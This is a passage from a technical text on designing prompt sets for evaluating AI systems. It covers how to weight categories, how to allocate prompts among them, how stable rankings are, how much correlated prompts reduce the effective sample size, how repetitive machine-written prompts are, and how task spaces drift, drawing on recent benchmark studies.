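A prompt set can cover the inputs well and still miss failures. In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) compared input coverage with failure detection, using 1,500 questions about pictures. They altered each picture in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors, with four levels of strength for every alteration. Combining one picture alteration with one question alteration gives 400 versions of each question. They ran all of them on four open models and collected 2.6 million answers, so they knew exactly where each model failed.

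Wan and Wang looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in the original form and with each of the 40 single alterations. For the two Qwen models, fewer than 0.6% of the answers to versions that combined alterations were wrong, but 26% to 29% of the questions had at least one wrong answer. In one case, a model correctly answered "black" after a slight blur or after a few misread letters, but answered "brown" when both occurred.

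Wan and Wang then asked how many of the affected questions a tester would find with only 25 of the 400 combinations.

| Order of testing | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array for pairs (average of 64 arrays) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays include all 121 pairs of alteration types and strengths. Testing the strongest alterations first starts with 25 combinations that include only 46 of those pairs (38%), but it found more failures than the best of the 64 arrays for every model. Including every pair was less useful than starting with the strongest alterations because many failures occur only with a particular combination of all four settings, and they are more common when the alterations are strong.

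These failures are probably real. When Wan and Wang reran the Qwen models' failures, about 90% recurred, while fewer than 1% of a matched group of correct answers became failures. But the models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and blur and typing errors are very different from the axes of a typical taxonomy. A learned order also needs complete results from earlier models, which required collecting hundreds of thousands of answers.

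A prompt set that concentrates on likely failures gives a pessimistic estimate of average performance, just as a set selected for difficulty does. Once several generators have run all 486 prompts of the running example, the designers will know which cells produce the most failures and can write extra prompts for those cells to test each new generator. They should report those results separately, because adding the extra prompts to the main set would lower every generator's score even if no generator had become worse.

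## Balance and weighting

*Balance* describes how designers divide prompts among categories or cells. An even split gives the highest entropy but isn't always the right choice. The *weight* of a category or cell is its share of the final score. People easily confuse balance and weight because, in a plain average over all prompts, a category with 20% of the prompts gets 20% of the weight.

Designers can also set the weights separately. If cell $c$ has weight $w_c$ and success rate $s_c$, and the weights add up to 1, the weighted score is

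$$S = \sum_c w_c s_c.$$

If the cell has $n_c$ prompts and all prompts are independent, the variance of the score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \sum_c w_c^2\, \frac{s_c(1-s_c)}{n_c}.$$

The number of prompts appears only in the variance. The weights therefore determine what the score measures, and the counts determine how precisely it does so. (If some prompts are near-copies of others, the true variance is larger.)

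Suppose the designers of the running example add 100 prompts about written signs. Under a plain average, that domain's weight rises from 17% to 31%. If they fix each domain's weight at one sixth, the extra prompts only make the estimate for signs more precise.

### A reversal

Weights can decide which system comes first. The table shows two language models with scores in coding and writing.

| | Coding | Writing | Total with equal weights | Total with 70% coding, 30% writing |
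|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 75 | **81** |
| Model B | 80 | 75 | **77.5** | 78.5 |

A leads by 10 points in coding and B leads by 15 in writing. If coding has weight $w$ and writing has weight $1-w$, A comes first when $10w > 15(1-w)$, that is, when $w > 0.6$. This threshold is more useful to readers than either ranking, because they only have to decide whether coding makes up more than 60% of what they need.

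Redrawing the categories can have the same effect, even when the models' answers don't change. Suppose the designers split writing into letters and stories, and each model scores the same on both. With three equally weighted categories, A scores 70 and B scores 76.7, so B's lead grows from 2.5 points to 6.7. If they split coding into new programs and repairs instead, A scores 80 and B scores 78.3, which puts A first.

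One remedy is to divide a category's weight among its parts. Letters and stories would then get 25% each, and the totals would return to 75 and 77.5. This protects the score against later splits but doesn't justify the original division into coding and writing.

A grid has a similar problem when some of its cells are impossible. If the running example had 12 impossible cells, all about abstract ideas, equal weights for the remaining 150 cells would give abstract ideas 10% of the score and each of the other five domains 18%. Equal weights for the six domains would give each 17%.

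### Equal, usage-based and stakes-based weights

There are three common ways to set weights, and each produces an estimate of something different.

| Weights | How designers set them | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | One divided by the number of categories | Average success in a category picked at random from the list |
| Usage-based | Each category's share of real requests | Success on a request picked at random from those users |
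| Stakes-based | Share of requests multiplied by the cost of a failure | The share of the possible cost of failure that the system avoids |

Equal weights suit a developer who wants to find weak areas and has no particular users in mind. Usage-based weights suit someone choosing a system for a known group of people. Stakes-based weights make sense when some failures are much worse than others.

For example, imagine a chatbot for which 2% of requests are about medicine doses, and a wrong dose is 50 times as costly as any other mistake. The stakes-based weight for doses is

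$$\frac{0.02 \times 50}{0.02 \times 50 + 0.98 \times 1} = 0.505,$$

or about half the score. If the designers still distributed 486 prompts according to usage, only 10 would concern doses. With a success rate of 90% everywhere, the standard error of the total would be 4.8 points. An even split between doses and everything else would reduce it to 1.4 points.

It is difficult to estimate how serious each failure would be, and people will disagree about it. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) suggests starting more modestly, by asking which failures are most serious before writing any tests. Commey also recommends larger samples for higher-risk systems. In the paper's experiments, a change to the instructions could affect one task much more than another. When Commey added general rules to the user's prompt, Qwen 2.5 passed nine of 30 tests on answering from documents with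 citations, down from 26. For a legal search tool, this loss would probably outweigh any improvement in formatting.

Even with carefully chosen weights, an average lets strength in one category make up for weakness in another. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which proposes ranking models by voting rules, questions whether this is acceptable. For example, excellent poems don't make up for wrong medicine doses, so a separate pass mark for dose questions is better than a large weight. Checking that a system meets the pass mark takes many prompts. To be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of dose questions, the designers would need about 300 independent questions with no failures.

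### What people ask chatbots

The latest large source of data for usage-based weights is version 3.0 of OpenAI Signals, released in October 2026. For this dataset, a language model sorts a million consumer ChatGPT requests per month by topic. Rijo (2026) reports the share of requests by topic in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 |
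|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as how-to advice and tutoring | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help, such as programming and mathematics | 13.5% | 4.6% |

Looking up information makes up about another fifth, roughly as much as writing, according to Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*.

Weights based on such data go out of date quickly. Suppose a chatbot succeeds on 50% of media requests and 80% of all others. It scores 79.4 with the weights from July 2024 and 77.4 with those from September 2026, although the chatbot hasn't changed. Designers who update the weights should therefore recalculate the scores of older systems.

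OpenAI's *Signals individual data* covers only accounts that individuals manage. It leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it probably underrepresents business and technical use, according to OpenAI. Some of the fall in technical help may reflect programmers moving to Codex. The sample also excludes people under 18, people who have deleted their accounts and people who don't let OpenAI train on their data.

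These exclusions can change a ranking. With technical help as a proxy for coding, coding makes up only 18% of consumer requests for coding or writing, and model B beats model A by about 11 points. In a software company, coding could easily exceed 60% of these requests, which would put model A first.

OpenAI's topic shares can't serve as weights for a domain axis with categories such as medicine and law, because most of the topics are types of task, not subjects. For example, a request to translate a medical leaflet counts as writing, and a request for advice on getting fit counts as practical guidance. According to the notes to the first version of the data, OpenAI instructs the classifier to select the "capability" the user wants.

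The notes also contain a real example of the splitting problem. They list 21 detailed labels in six topics, excluding a group for other and unclear requests, and five of the labels belong to writing. Writing would make up 17% of a benchmark's score if the topics were weighted equally, and 24% if the labels were.

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* classifies subjects. It uses 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that a panel of Americans shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Three of its figures could each measure how much people use ChatGPT for health.

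| What Rutgers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Conversations mainly about health and medicine | 10.2% |
| Conversations about health when a classifier read every one, including emotional support | 22% |
| People with at least one conversation in which health was the main or a secondary subject | 49% |

A designer could defend a weight based on any of these, but they measure different things, and the last would need rescaling because one person can count towards several subjects. OpenAI counts individual messages, so long conversations influence its data more than short ones. The Rutgers panel consists of people in one country who chose to share their conversations, and they may use ChatGPT differently from people who declined.

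Benchmarks of office work have more closely matched usage data to draw on. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) accompanies data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Its categories come from the same US occupational database that researchers have used to measure the coverage of agent benchmarks. But the data describe what people ask a consumer chatbot to do at work, which may be very different from how they spend their working day.

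None of these sources reports how often each combination of topic, specificity, complexity and difficulty occurs, which a full grid would need. The designers could label a few thousand real requests, or use published shares for the domains and equal weights within each domain. For the running example, they would need requests to image generators, because the share of chatbot requests that involve media doesn't show which pictures people want.

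### Equal counts in a safety benchmark

Real-world usage is a poor guide to weighting prompts in safety tests, because most users never make the unsafe requests these tests need to cover. Designers often give each category the same number of prompts instead. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), which tests whether language models refuse unsafe requests, first had 45 categories with ten prompts each, or 450 in total. A later version and the dataset released in March 2025, *sorry bench 202503*, both have 44 categories and 440 base prompts.

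Equal counts were a response to uneven earlier datasets. *SORRY-Bench* reports in its abstract that tests about self-harm were less than a third as common as tests about fraud in the ten datasets it examined. Under a plain average, a model's behaviour on fraud would have had over three times as much influence on its overall score as its behaviour on self-harm.

Each of the 44 categories has the same number of prompts, so each gets 2.3% of the score. This includes "Legal Consulting Advice", which the dataset's page gives as an example of something a developer might permit. According to the page, users can choose the categories that concern them, and the first 24 are the ones people usually consider more prominent. Keeping only those 24 would raise the weight of each to 4.2%. With only ten prompts per category, category scores are imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points at a success rate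 of 70%.

### Are equal weights neutral?

The usual defence of equal weights is that nobody knows how much each category matters, so treating them all alike favours none.

However, designers usually know something about how common different requests are. For consumer chatbots, the OpenAI data show that writing is much more common than technical help, even if the exact ratio is uncertain. A designer who weights the two equally ignores this difference, which may be reasonable if rare requests are important, but it needs a reason.

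For a new kind of system, there may be no information about how to weight the categories. Even then, ignorance doesn't determine a single set of weights, because equal weights depend on how the categories are divided. Someone with no view about coding and writing would give each a weight of one half. If writing were split into letters and stories, the same person would give each of the three categories one third, so writing as a whole would get two thirds. Philosophers raise the same objection to the principle of indifference, the rule that equal ignorance calls for equal probabilities.

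Equal weights also don't give categories equal influence on the ranking. A category in which all systems score between 88 and 90 can hardly change the order, while one with scores from 30 to 90 can determine it. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, show how errors in the answer key can have this effect. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of a task's answers stays as it was and random answers replace the rest. If a system originally scored $s$ and any system scores $p$ against random answers, its expected score becomes

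$$\alpha s + (1-\alpha)p.$$

The second term is the same for every system, so the gap between any two systems shrinks to $\alpha$ times its original size. This affects the ranking in the same way as multiplying the task's weight by $\alpha$. If random answers replaced 40% of the writing answers in the example above, B's lead in writing would fall from 15 points to 9, less than A's 10-point lead in coding, so A would come first even with equal weights.

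Zhang and Hardt add that averages favour progress on easy tasks. If a developer can gain ten points in coding with the same effort as two points in writing, working on coding raises an equally weighted average more.

Defenders of equal weights can reply that designers only need to publish the cell label and result for each prompt, so that readers can apply their own weights. This is a good reply, although it has limits. Publishing the data takes almost no effort, and nobody then has to accept the designers' view of what matters.

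Reweighting makes a score less precise. If success rates are similar in all categories, the reweighted score is as precise as a plain average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_c w_c^2/n_c}$$

prompts. Suppose a sign maker gives written signs 60% of the weight and each of the other five domains 8%. The running example's 486 prompts are then worth about 207, and at 70% success the standard error rises from 2.1 to 3.2 points. Someone who puts half the weight on a single cell of three prompts will have a standard error of at least 13 points.

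Readers also can't weight categories that have no prompts, or separate subjects that the designers combined under one label. Readers who choose weights after seeing the results can look for ones that favour the system they already prefer, and companies that sell these systems have an obvious reason to do so. Most readers will repeat the published total without reweighting it, so the designers still need to explain their default weights.

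### How many prompts each cell needs

Once the weights are fixed, the designers can decide how to divide the budget. *Proportional allocation* gives each category prompts in proportion to its weight. *Equal allocation* gives every category the same number. The third option, *Neyman allocation*, gives more prompts to categories with large weights or variable results:

$$n_c = n\,\frac{w_c\sqrt{s_c(1-s_c)}}{\sum_j w_j\sqrt{s_j(1-s_j)}}.$$

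This minimises the variance of the total for a budget of $n$ prompts. The table applies all three to model A, with 100 prompts and weights of 70% for coding and 30% for writing.

| Allocation | Coding prompts | Writing prompts | Standard error of total | Standard error for writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 70 | 30 | 3.7 points | 8.9 points |
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 3.6 points | 6.9 points |
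| Neyman | 59 | 41 | 3.6 points | 7.7 points |

The total is almost equally precise in all three cases, but the writing score is noticeably more precise with equal allocation. The variance of pass-or-fail results changes little over a wide range of success rates, so Neyman allocation greatly reduces the number of prompts needed only when systems nearly always pass or nearly always fail in some categories. The best division also depends on the system. For model B, it would be 68 coding prompts and 32 writing prompts. Since a benchmark uses the same prompts for every system, equal allocation is a sensible default when designers want to compare categories, provided that no category has most of the weight.

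The running example has equal allocation. At a 70% success rate, the standard error is 26 points for a cell and about 5 points for a domain. A generator's scores in two domains would therefore have to differ by about 14 points for the designers to be confident that the difference isn't due to chance.

With only three prompts per cell, the variance formula needs a small correction because the designers have to use the observed success rate in place of the unknown true rate. If a generator passes all three prompts in a cell, which happens 34% of the time at a true rate of 70%, the formula gives a variance of zero. On average, it gives two thirds of the true variance. Dividing by $n_c - 1$ instead of $n_c$ corrects the average.

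### Proportional and equal subsets compared

The effect of allocation can partly be measured. In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) drew smaller subsets from existing benchmarks and checked whether they ranked 66 language models in the same order as the full sets. They drew each kind of subset 1,000 times. The table gives the average rank correlation with the full benchmark for the three benchmarks that have category labels.

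| Benchmark | Prompts kept | Random | Proportional to categories | Equal per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 116 of 446 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.979 |
| MMLU-Pro | 284 of 1,000 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| Omni-MATH | 332 of 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The three methods are almost indistinguishable. This is surprising because Kjorvezir and colleagues scored each subset with a plain average, so giving categories equal numbers of prompts also gave them equal weight in the score. In the full MMLU-Pro set, mathematics has 12.5% of the prompts and computer science has 3.4%, whereas equal shares would give each of the 14 categories 7.1%.

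The paper's own method removes prompts that are close in meaning to others, which also evens out the categories. It kept model rankings nearly as close to the original as random subsets did, but it changed models' scores more, by 3.6 to 4.8 percentage points on these benchmarks compared with 1.6 to 3.0 for random subsets. Rebalancing can make a benchmark easier or harder for all models at once, which changes their scores more than their order.

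Weights may still matter despite these results. The 66 models probably differ widely in ability, so most pairs keep their order whatever the weights. The top of the ranking is less stable. In the smallest subsets, with about 11 prompts, the models that appeared in both top-five lists made up only 31% of all those that appeared in either. The categories are also fairly similar academic subjects, and a model good at physics is likely to be good at mathematics, whereas a model good at repairing code may write poor letters.

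### Gains from sampling and from estimation

Designers who need human judgements can rarely afford them for every output, so they also have to choose which outputs people judge. A judge model can score every output cheaply, and its scores can guide that choice and correct the resulting estimate. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the gain from each use separately by hiding existing human judgements and then revealing them for a quarter of the outputs.

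They first sorted the outputs into ten bins by automatic score, sampled from each bin in proportion to its size, and weighted the human results by bin size. They then tested two refinements.

| Change | Effect on mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Ten bins instead of none, on data about which answer people prefer | 7% to 38% lower |
| Best possible linear correction, after binning | A further 1.00% to 5.27% lower |
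| More human judgements where the automatic scores predict more variation | Between 49.5% lower and 71.7% higher |

The correction adds little because the bins already use most of the information in the scores. Changing the allocation has much larger effects, but they can be helpful or harmful. In the last row, the new allocation helped for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems.

For one system, human judgements didn't vary in the five lowest bins, so some could safely be moved to other bins. For another, the automatic scores in the top bin were close to 1, and the rule cut that bin from 25 human judgements to five. But people approved of only 77% of the answers in that bin, so five were too few. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within the bins and a weighted human average.

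The same caution applies to giving a cell fewer prompts because a judge model predicts that it will be easy. Liu and colleagues also found that scoring each system more accurately doesn't always make it easier to pick the best one, so designers who mainly want a ranking should test the ranking directly.

### Diversity and stability

If one system beats another in every category, it ranks higher under any weights. Weights affect the order only when categories rank the systems differently, which is more likely in a benchmark with varied categories. Zhang and Hardt measured this on seven benchmarks that average scores over several tasks.

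The diversity measure is 0 if all tasks rank the models in the same order and close to 1 if the rankings have nothing in common. The sensitivity measure comes from a search for the pattern of random answers across tasks that would change the overall ranking most. Random answers act like a change in weights, so this is in effect a search for the most disruptive weights. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that could swap places was 0.96 across a set of benchmarks that included three artificial or control ones.

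| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that could swap | Largest move by one model, as a share of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

SuperGLUE and GLUE consist of fairly similar language tasks, while OpenLLM combines common sense, mathematics and science. These results are worst cases, because the search could replace nearly all of a task's answers and so almost remove the task. People can easily disagree about weights by a factor of two, and requiring at least half of each task's answers to stay keeps the weights within a factor of two of each other. Under that limit, the share of OpenLLM model pairs that could swap places fell to 13%, but one model could still move 45% of the way through the ranking.

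Some benchmarks rank the models on each task and count how often each model beats another, instead of averaging scores. This prevents a task with widely spread scores from dominating, but the result can then depend on which other models are included. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, three models (X, Y and Z) are compared on nine tasks, and a fourth, W, is added later.

| Number of tasks | Order before W joins | Order after W joins |
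|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

X and Y are tied with ten wins each before W is added. W loses to Y on all nine tasks but to X on only six, which brings Y to 19 wins and X to 16, even though the results between X and Y haven't changed on any task.

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that methods that use only rankings can't avoid such problems in general. If such a method compares at least three models, always follows a unanimous preference and doesn't let any single task decide everything, then for some combinations of rankings, either the result will be inconsistent or the order of two models will depend on a third.

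On more than half of the 11 benchmarks of this kind, Zhang and Hardt could move a leading model by at least half the length of the leaders' ranking just by adding weaker models. On seven of the 11, half the ranking is only about two places, because those benchmarks include just 26 models and Zhang and Hardt counted the top fifth as leaders.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, reply that Arrow's result covers every possible combination of rankings, while real benchmarks may produce only combinations that avoid the problems. They studied rankings by different measures, such as accuracy and speed, on the 57 subjects of MMLU and found that the problems do occur. On 44 subjects, adding one model changed the order near the top. On world history, for example, adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already ranked, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to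 fifth.

But majority voting between each pair of models gives a consistent order if the rankings are *single-peaked*, meaning that the models can be arranged in one line so that, for each measure, models rank lower the further they are on either side of the top-ranked model. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and the condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of them (41%). Designers can check whether it holds for their own benchmark, but they shouldn't assume it.

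Designers who average scores can test how much a lead depends on the weights. Suppose generator X leads generator Y by 24, 16, 12 and 8 points in four domains of the running example and trails by 8 and 20 points in the other two. With equal weights, X leads by 5.3 points. To find the worst case for X, the designers give the domains where Y leads as much weight as they consider reasonable. If each domain may have between 12% and 25% of the weight, X still leads by at least 0.4 points. If the range is 10% to 30%, Y can lead by up to 2.4 points. The designers can report that X comes first for any weights in the narrower range, apart from sampling error, and that the order may reverse for readers who care mainly about the two domains where Y is better.

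## Why a full grid can still be narrow

A prompt set is *narrow* if its score depends on a small part of the task space it is meant to represent. Sometimes the reason is obvious. Arena-Hard-Auto's filter removes vague, simple prompts, for example, and FLAME kept only hard questions. Having prompts in every cell prevents narrowness only if four premises hold.

1. The axes capture every property of a request that affects how well systems do.
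2. The labels are right, so each prompt belongs in its cell.
3. Prompts within a cell are interchangeable, so a few of them can stand for the rest.
4. The task space has not moved since the designers drew the grid.
5. Therefore, a set with prompts in every cell, suitably weighted, represents the whole task space.

The conclusion follows, but no real benchmark fully satisfies any of the premises. The important questions are how far a benchmark departs from each premise and how much that changes the score.

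### Missing axes

Suppose that some property of requests affects success but isn't one of the axes. If a share $q$ of the prompts and a share $r$ of real requests have the property, and a system's success rates with and without it are $s_1$ and $s_0$, the score is too high by

$$(q - r)(s_1 - s_0).$$

The error is zero if the property makes no difference to success, or if the prompts have it as often as real requests do. A random sample of real requests therefore helps limit the error even for properties nobody has thought of, because it brings $q$ close to $r$ for every property at once. When people or models write prompts to fill cells, nothing keeps $q$ close to $r$ for the properties nobody has considered.

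Messy input is a well-documented case. *RealSWE* (2026) compared 718 real requests for coding help with 1,229 problems from two versions of SWE-bench. In 88% of the real requests, users gave little more than the problem itself, as in "Server crashes on empty input, fix it." Only 7% of the SWE-bench problems were that sparse. If an agent solved 70% of detailed problems and 50% of sparse ones, the formula gives (0.07 − 0.88)(50 − 70) = 16.2, so SWE-bench would overstate its success rate on real requests by about 16 percentage points. Adding more kinds of bug or programming languages would not correct this error.

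In the running example, the specificity axis covers sparse requests but not typing errors, slang or half-finished sentences. The designers could rewrite one prompt from each cell the way users type and compare the results with those for the originals.

Language, culture and multi-turn use are also often missing. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 129 public prompt collections, for training as well as testing. Most of the prompts are in English and come from Western platforms such as GitHub and Reddit. Only 17 of the collections (13%) consist mainly of multi-turn conversations.

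Making language a full axis with ten languages would turn 162 cells into 1,620. Translating one randomly chosen prompt from each cell and running both versions would take less work. This would show the average effect of language, though not its effect in each cell.

A translated prompt still has the original author's subject. "A family eating Thanksgiving dinner" in Thai tests whether a generator can process a Thai prompt, but few people in Thailand would ask for that picture. To test how well the generator depicts different cultures, the designers need writers from those places to choose their own subjects within each cell. They also need judges from those places, because a judge from elsewhere may expect "a bride" to wear a white dress, which the prompt doesn't specify.

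A taxonomy built from real requests can still leave out culture. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sorted 26,070 open-ended chatbot requests into 17 subcategories and had GPT-4o flag any new types. GPT-4o found 314 further categories, and "Cultural" was one of the most prominent words in their names. Jiang and colleagues had kept only single requests in English, so the collection could not show whether the taxonomy also missed other languages or multi-turn use.

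Multi-turn use needs a different kind of prompt. Someone who has just received a picture of a dog on a sofa might type "make it smaller", which can't be understood without the earlier turn. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company benchmark of requests in which a language model can use software tools. The benchmark includes the stage of the dialogue as an axis and matches live traffic on domain, number of tools and number of steps. It compares the model's tool calls with reference calls but doesn't run them, since they would affect live systems, so it can't show whether the calls would have worked.

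### Wrong labels

A prompt is in the right cell of a grid only if all its labels are right, and separate agreement figures for each axis can make this look easier than it is. In the survey of prompt datasets, two people independently gave each of 129 collections six labels. Kappa was between 0.81 and 0.86 for five of the labels and 0.61 for the other, but all six labels matched for only 62 collections (48%). A whole collection is probably harder to label than a single prompt, although the errors combine in the same way.

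Suppose that all four labels in the running example are right for 60% of prompts. With three prompts per cell, about 6% of cells, or 10 of the 162, will contain only prompts that belong in other cells. Those cells look full, but their scores reflect performance on other cells. The remedy is the blind check described earlier, along with a report of how often two people agree on all four labels.

### Effective sample size

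Prompts within a cell are interchangeable only if each one is like a fresh random draw from all the requests that belong there. If several share a template, an author or an idea, their results tend to rise and fall together. When every pair of results has correlation $\rho$ and each result has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (n-1)\rho].$$

Setting this equal to $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, the variance for $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent prompts, gives the *effective sample size*:

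$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

The term in square brackets is the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Ten prompts with a correlation of 0.5 give about as much information as 10/5.5 ≈ 1.8 independent prompts. Adding more prompts of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective size can never exceed $1/\rho$.

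| Prompts | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

Correlation here means how much more alike the prompts' results are than those of random requests from the same cell, so prompts that all fail because the cell is hard don't count as correlated.

Correlations of 0.5 and above occur in practice. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has roughly 5,000 questions generated from a set of rules, with about 45 questions per rule. The average correlation within a rule was 0.90, so the benchmark is equivalent to only 127 to 133 independent questions. At 75% accuracy, the margin of error is 7.5 points, instead of the 1.2 points it would be if all the questions were independent. Repeated judgements can also be highly correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting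 Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by a judge model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

A much smaller correlation does more damage if it extends across the whole grid. Suppose one author writes all 486 prompts in the running example, and the results on any two prompts have a correlation of 0.02. The set then gives about as much information as 45 independent prompts. At a pass rate of 60%, this correlation means that the pass rates on different authors' sets have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, which seems plausible.

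### How much language models repeat themselves

Language models now often write the prompts, and they repeat themselves a lot. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models for 20,000 stories. The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of them and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary English novels. The training data is not a simple explanation for this. For the one model whose data is public, only 3.8% of the stories used in the later stages of training contained any of the 11 words most typical of the generated stories. The experiment was an extreme case, though, because all five of its prompts were versions of "Write a story."

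Jiang and colleagues gave over 70 models a more varied set of 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted the answers to numerical vectors and measured their similarity, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

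In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two answers to the same request will be more alike than answers to different requests. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% still had similarity scores above 0.8, so a high score can come from a shared topic and style. But the pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so topic and style don't explain all of the similarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river.

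The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither study measured what people would write. *NoveltyBench* (2025) did collect human answers to its prompts. The participants all worked or studied at one institution, so they were probably less varied than the general public, yet their answers were more diverse than those of most leading models at the time. The evidence shows that language models repeat themselves more than people do, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

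Prompts that fill every cell of a grid can still produce repetitive outputs. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) crossed 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and collected over 1.1 million poems from 16 models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all rhymes, compared with 12% in a much smaller collection of published human poems. Every model also rhymed thousands of different words at least occasionally, and Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models can produce variety but rarely do.

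### What this means for machine-written prompts

These stories and poems are answers to prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about how models write prompts. They don't imply that half of a machine-written prompt set will be about lighthouses, because the instruction changes from cell to cell. Within a cell, though, the instruction stays the same, which is much closer to the story experiment.

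In *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025) had a language model write 50 programming exercises for each cell in a grid of themes, such as cooking, and concepts, such as loops. By an automatic measure, a set of 50 contained only about eight distinct, usable exercises. Telling the model to list unusual ideas about the theme before considering the concept raised this to about 12. Three experts who sorted exercises into groups found about nine distinct ones with ordinary instructions and 16 with the idea-listing instructions. The experiment used one model, and each expert saw a different theme, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere.

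Giving the model a persona doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) found that prompts written by models using detailed personas were less diverse than human-written prompts on every measure.

However, prompts with similar wording don't necessarily produce correlated results. In Humanity's First Exam, four versions of a question could look equally hard, yet most models failed only one of them. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that whether sameness matters also depends on the task. Two riddles should differ in content, while two solutions to a mathematics problem should reach the same answer. For a prompt set, the differences that matter are those that affect whether systems succeed. Designers should therefore estimate $\rho$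 from scores and use similar wording only to find prompts worth checking.

A more direct test is whether machine-written prompts lead to the same decisions as real ones. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) found that they did not in a system that answers questions by searching a company's documents. Its designers had to decide whether a language model should expand each query before the search. Expansion raised the success rate by 32.9 points on machine-written keyword queries but by only 14.2 points on real queries, and ordinary search was enough for about 72% of the real queries. Real users typed seven words on average, often the exact words used in the article they needed, while the machine-written queries were longer and used a wider vocabulary.

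Machine-written questions can also work reasonably well. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), models' accuracy on one generated set correlated at 0.74 with their accuracy on human-written questions. On another set the correlation was 0.28, because the questions were so easy that every model scored close to 100%. A designer needs some human-written prompts for comparison to tell which case applies.

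### When the task space moves

A grid can become narrow even if its prompts stay the same, because users' requests change. If half the users of image generators switch to editing uploaded photographs, a set that asks only for new pictures will represent half as many users as before. Reweighting can correct for a shift between existing cells, such as the fall in writing requests to ChatGPT, but it can't add a kind of request that has no cell. Of the 129 prompt collections in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 118 were fixed snapshots. Fixed snapshots are useful for comparing systems over time, but their scores gradually become less informative about current use.

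The systems change too, and prompts that distinguished between last year's versions may do little to distinguish between the next ones. A study of spreadsheet agents shows how quickly this can happen.

### Spreadsheet tasks at Microsoft

*A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks* (Vasilescu, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes work with the team behind Microsoft's Excel Agent, an AI system that carries out requests in a spreadsheet. One run of the team's full benchmark took about four hours and cost roughly $1,000. The team needed to test many configurations (combinations of model, instructions and tools), so it wanted a small set of tasks that would predict the score on the full benchmark.

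The taxonomy, which they built with the procedure of Nickerson and colleagues, has 15 axes in three groups.

| What the axes describe | Axes |
|---|---|
| A table | Size, vocabulary, headers, structure, data types, cleanliness, language |
| The whole workbook | Size, structural complexity, domain |
| The request | Clarity, operations, task type, difficulty, abilities the agent needs |

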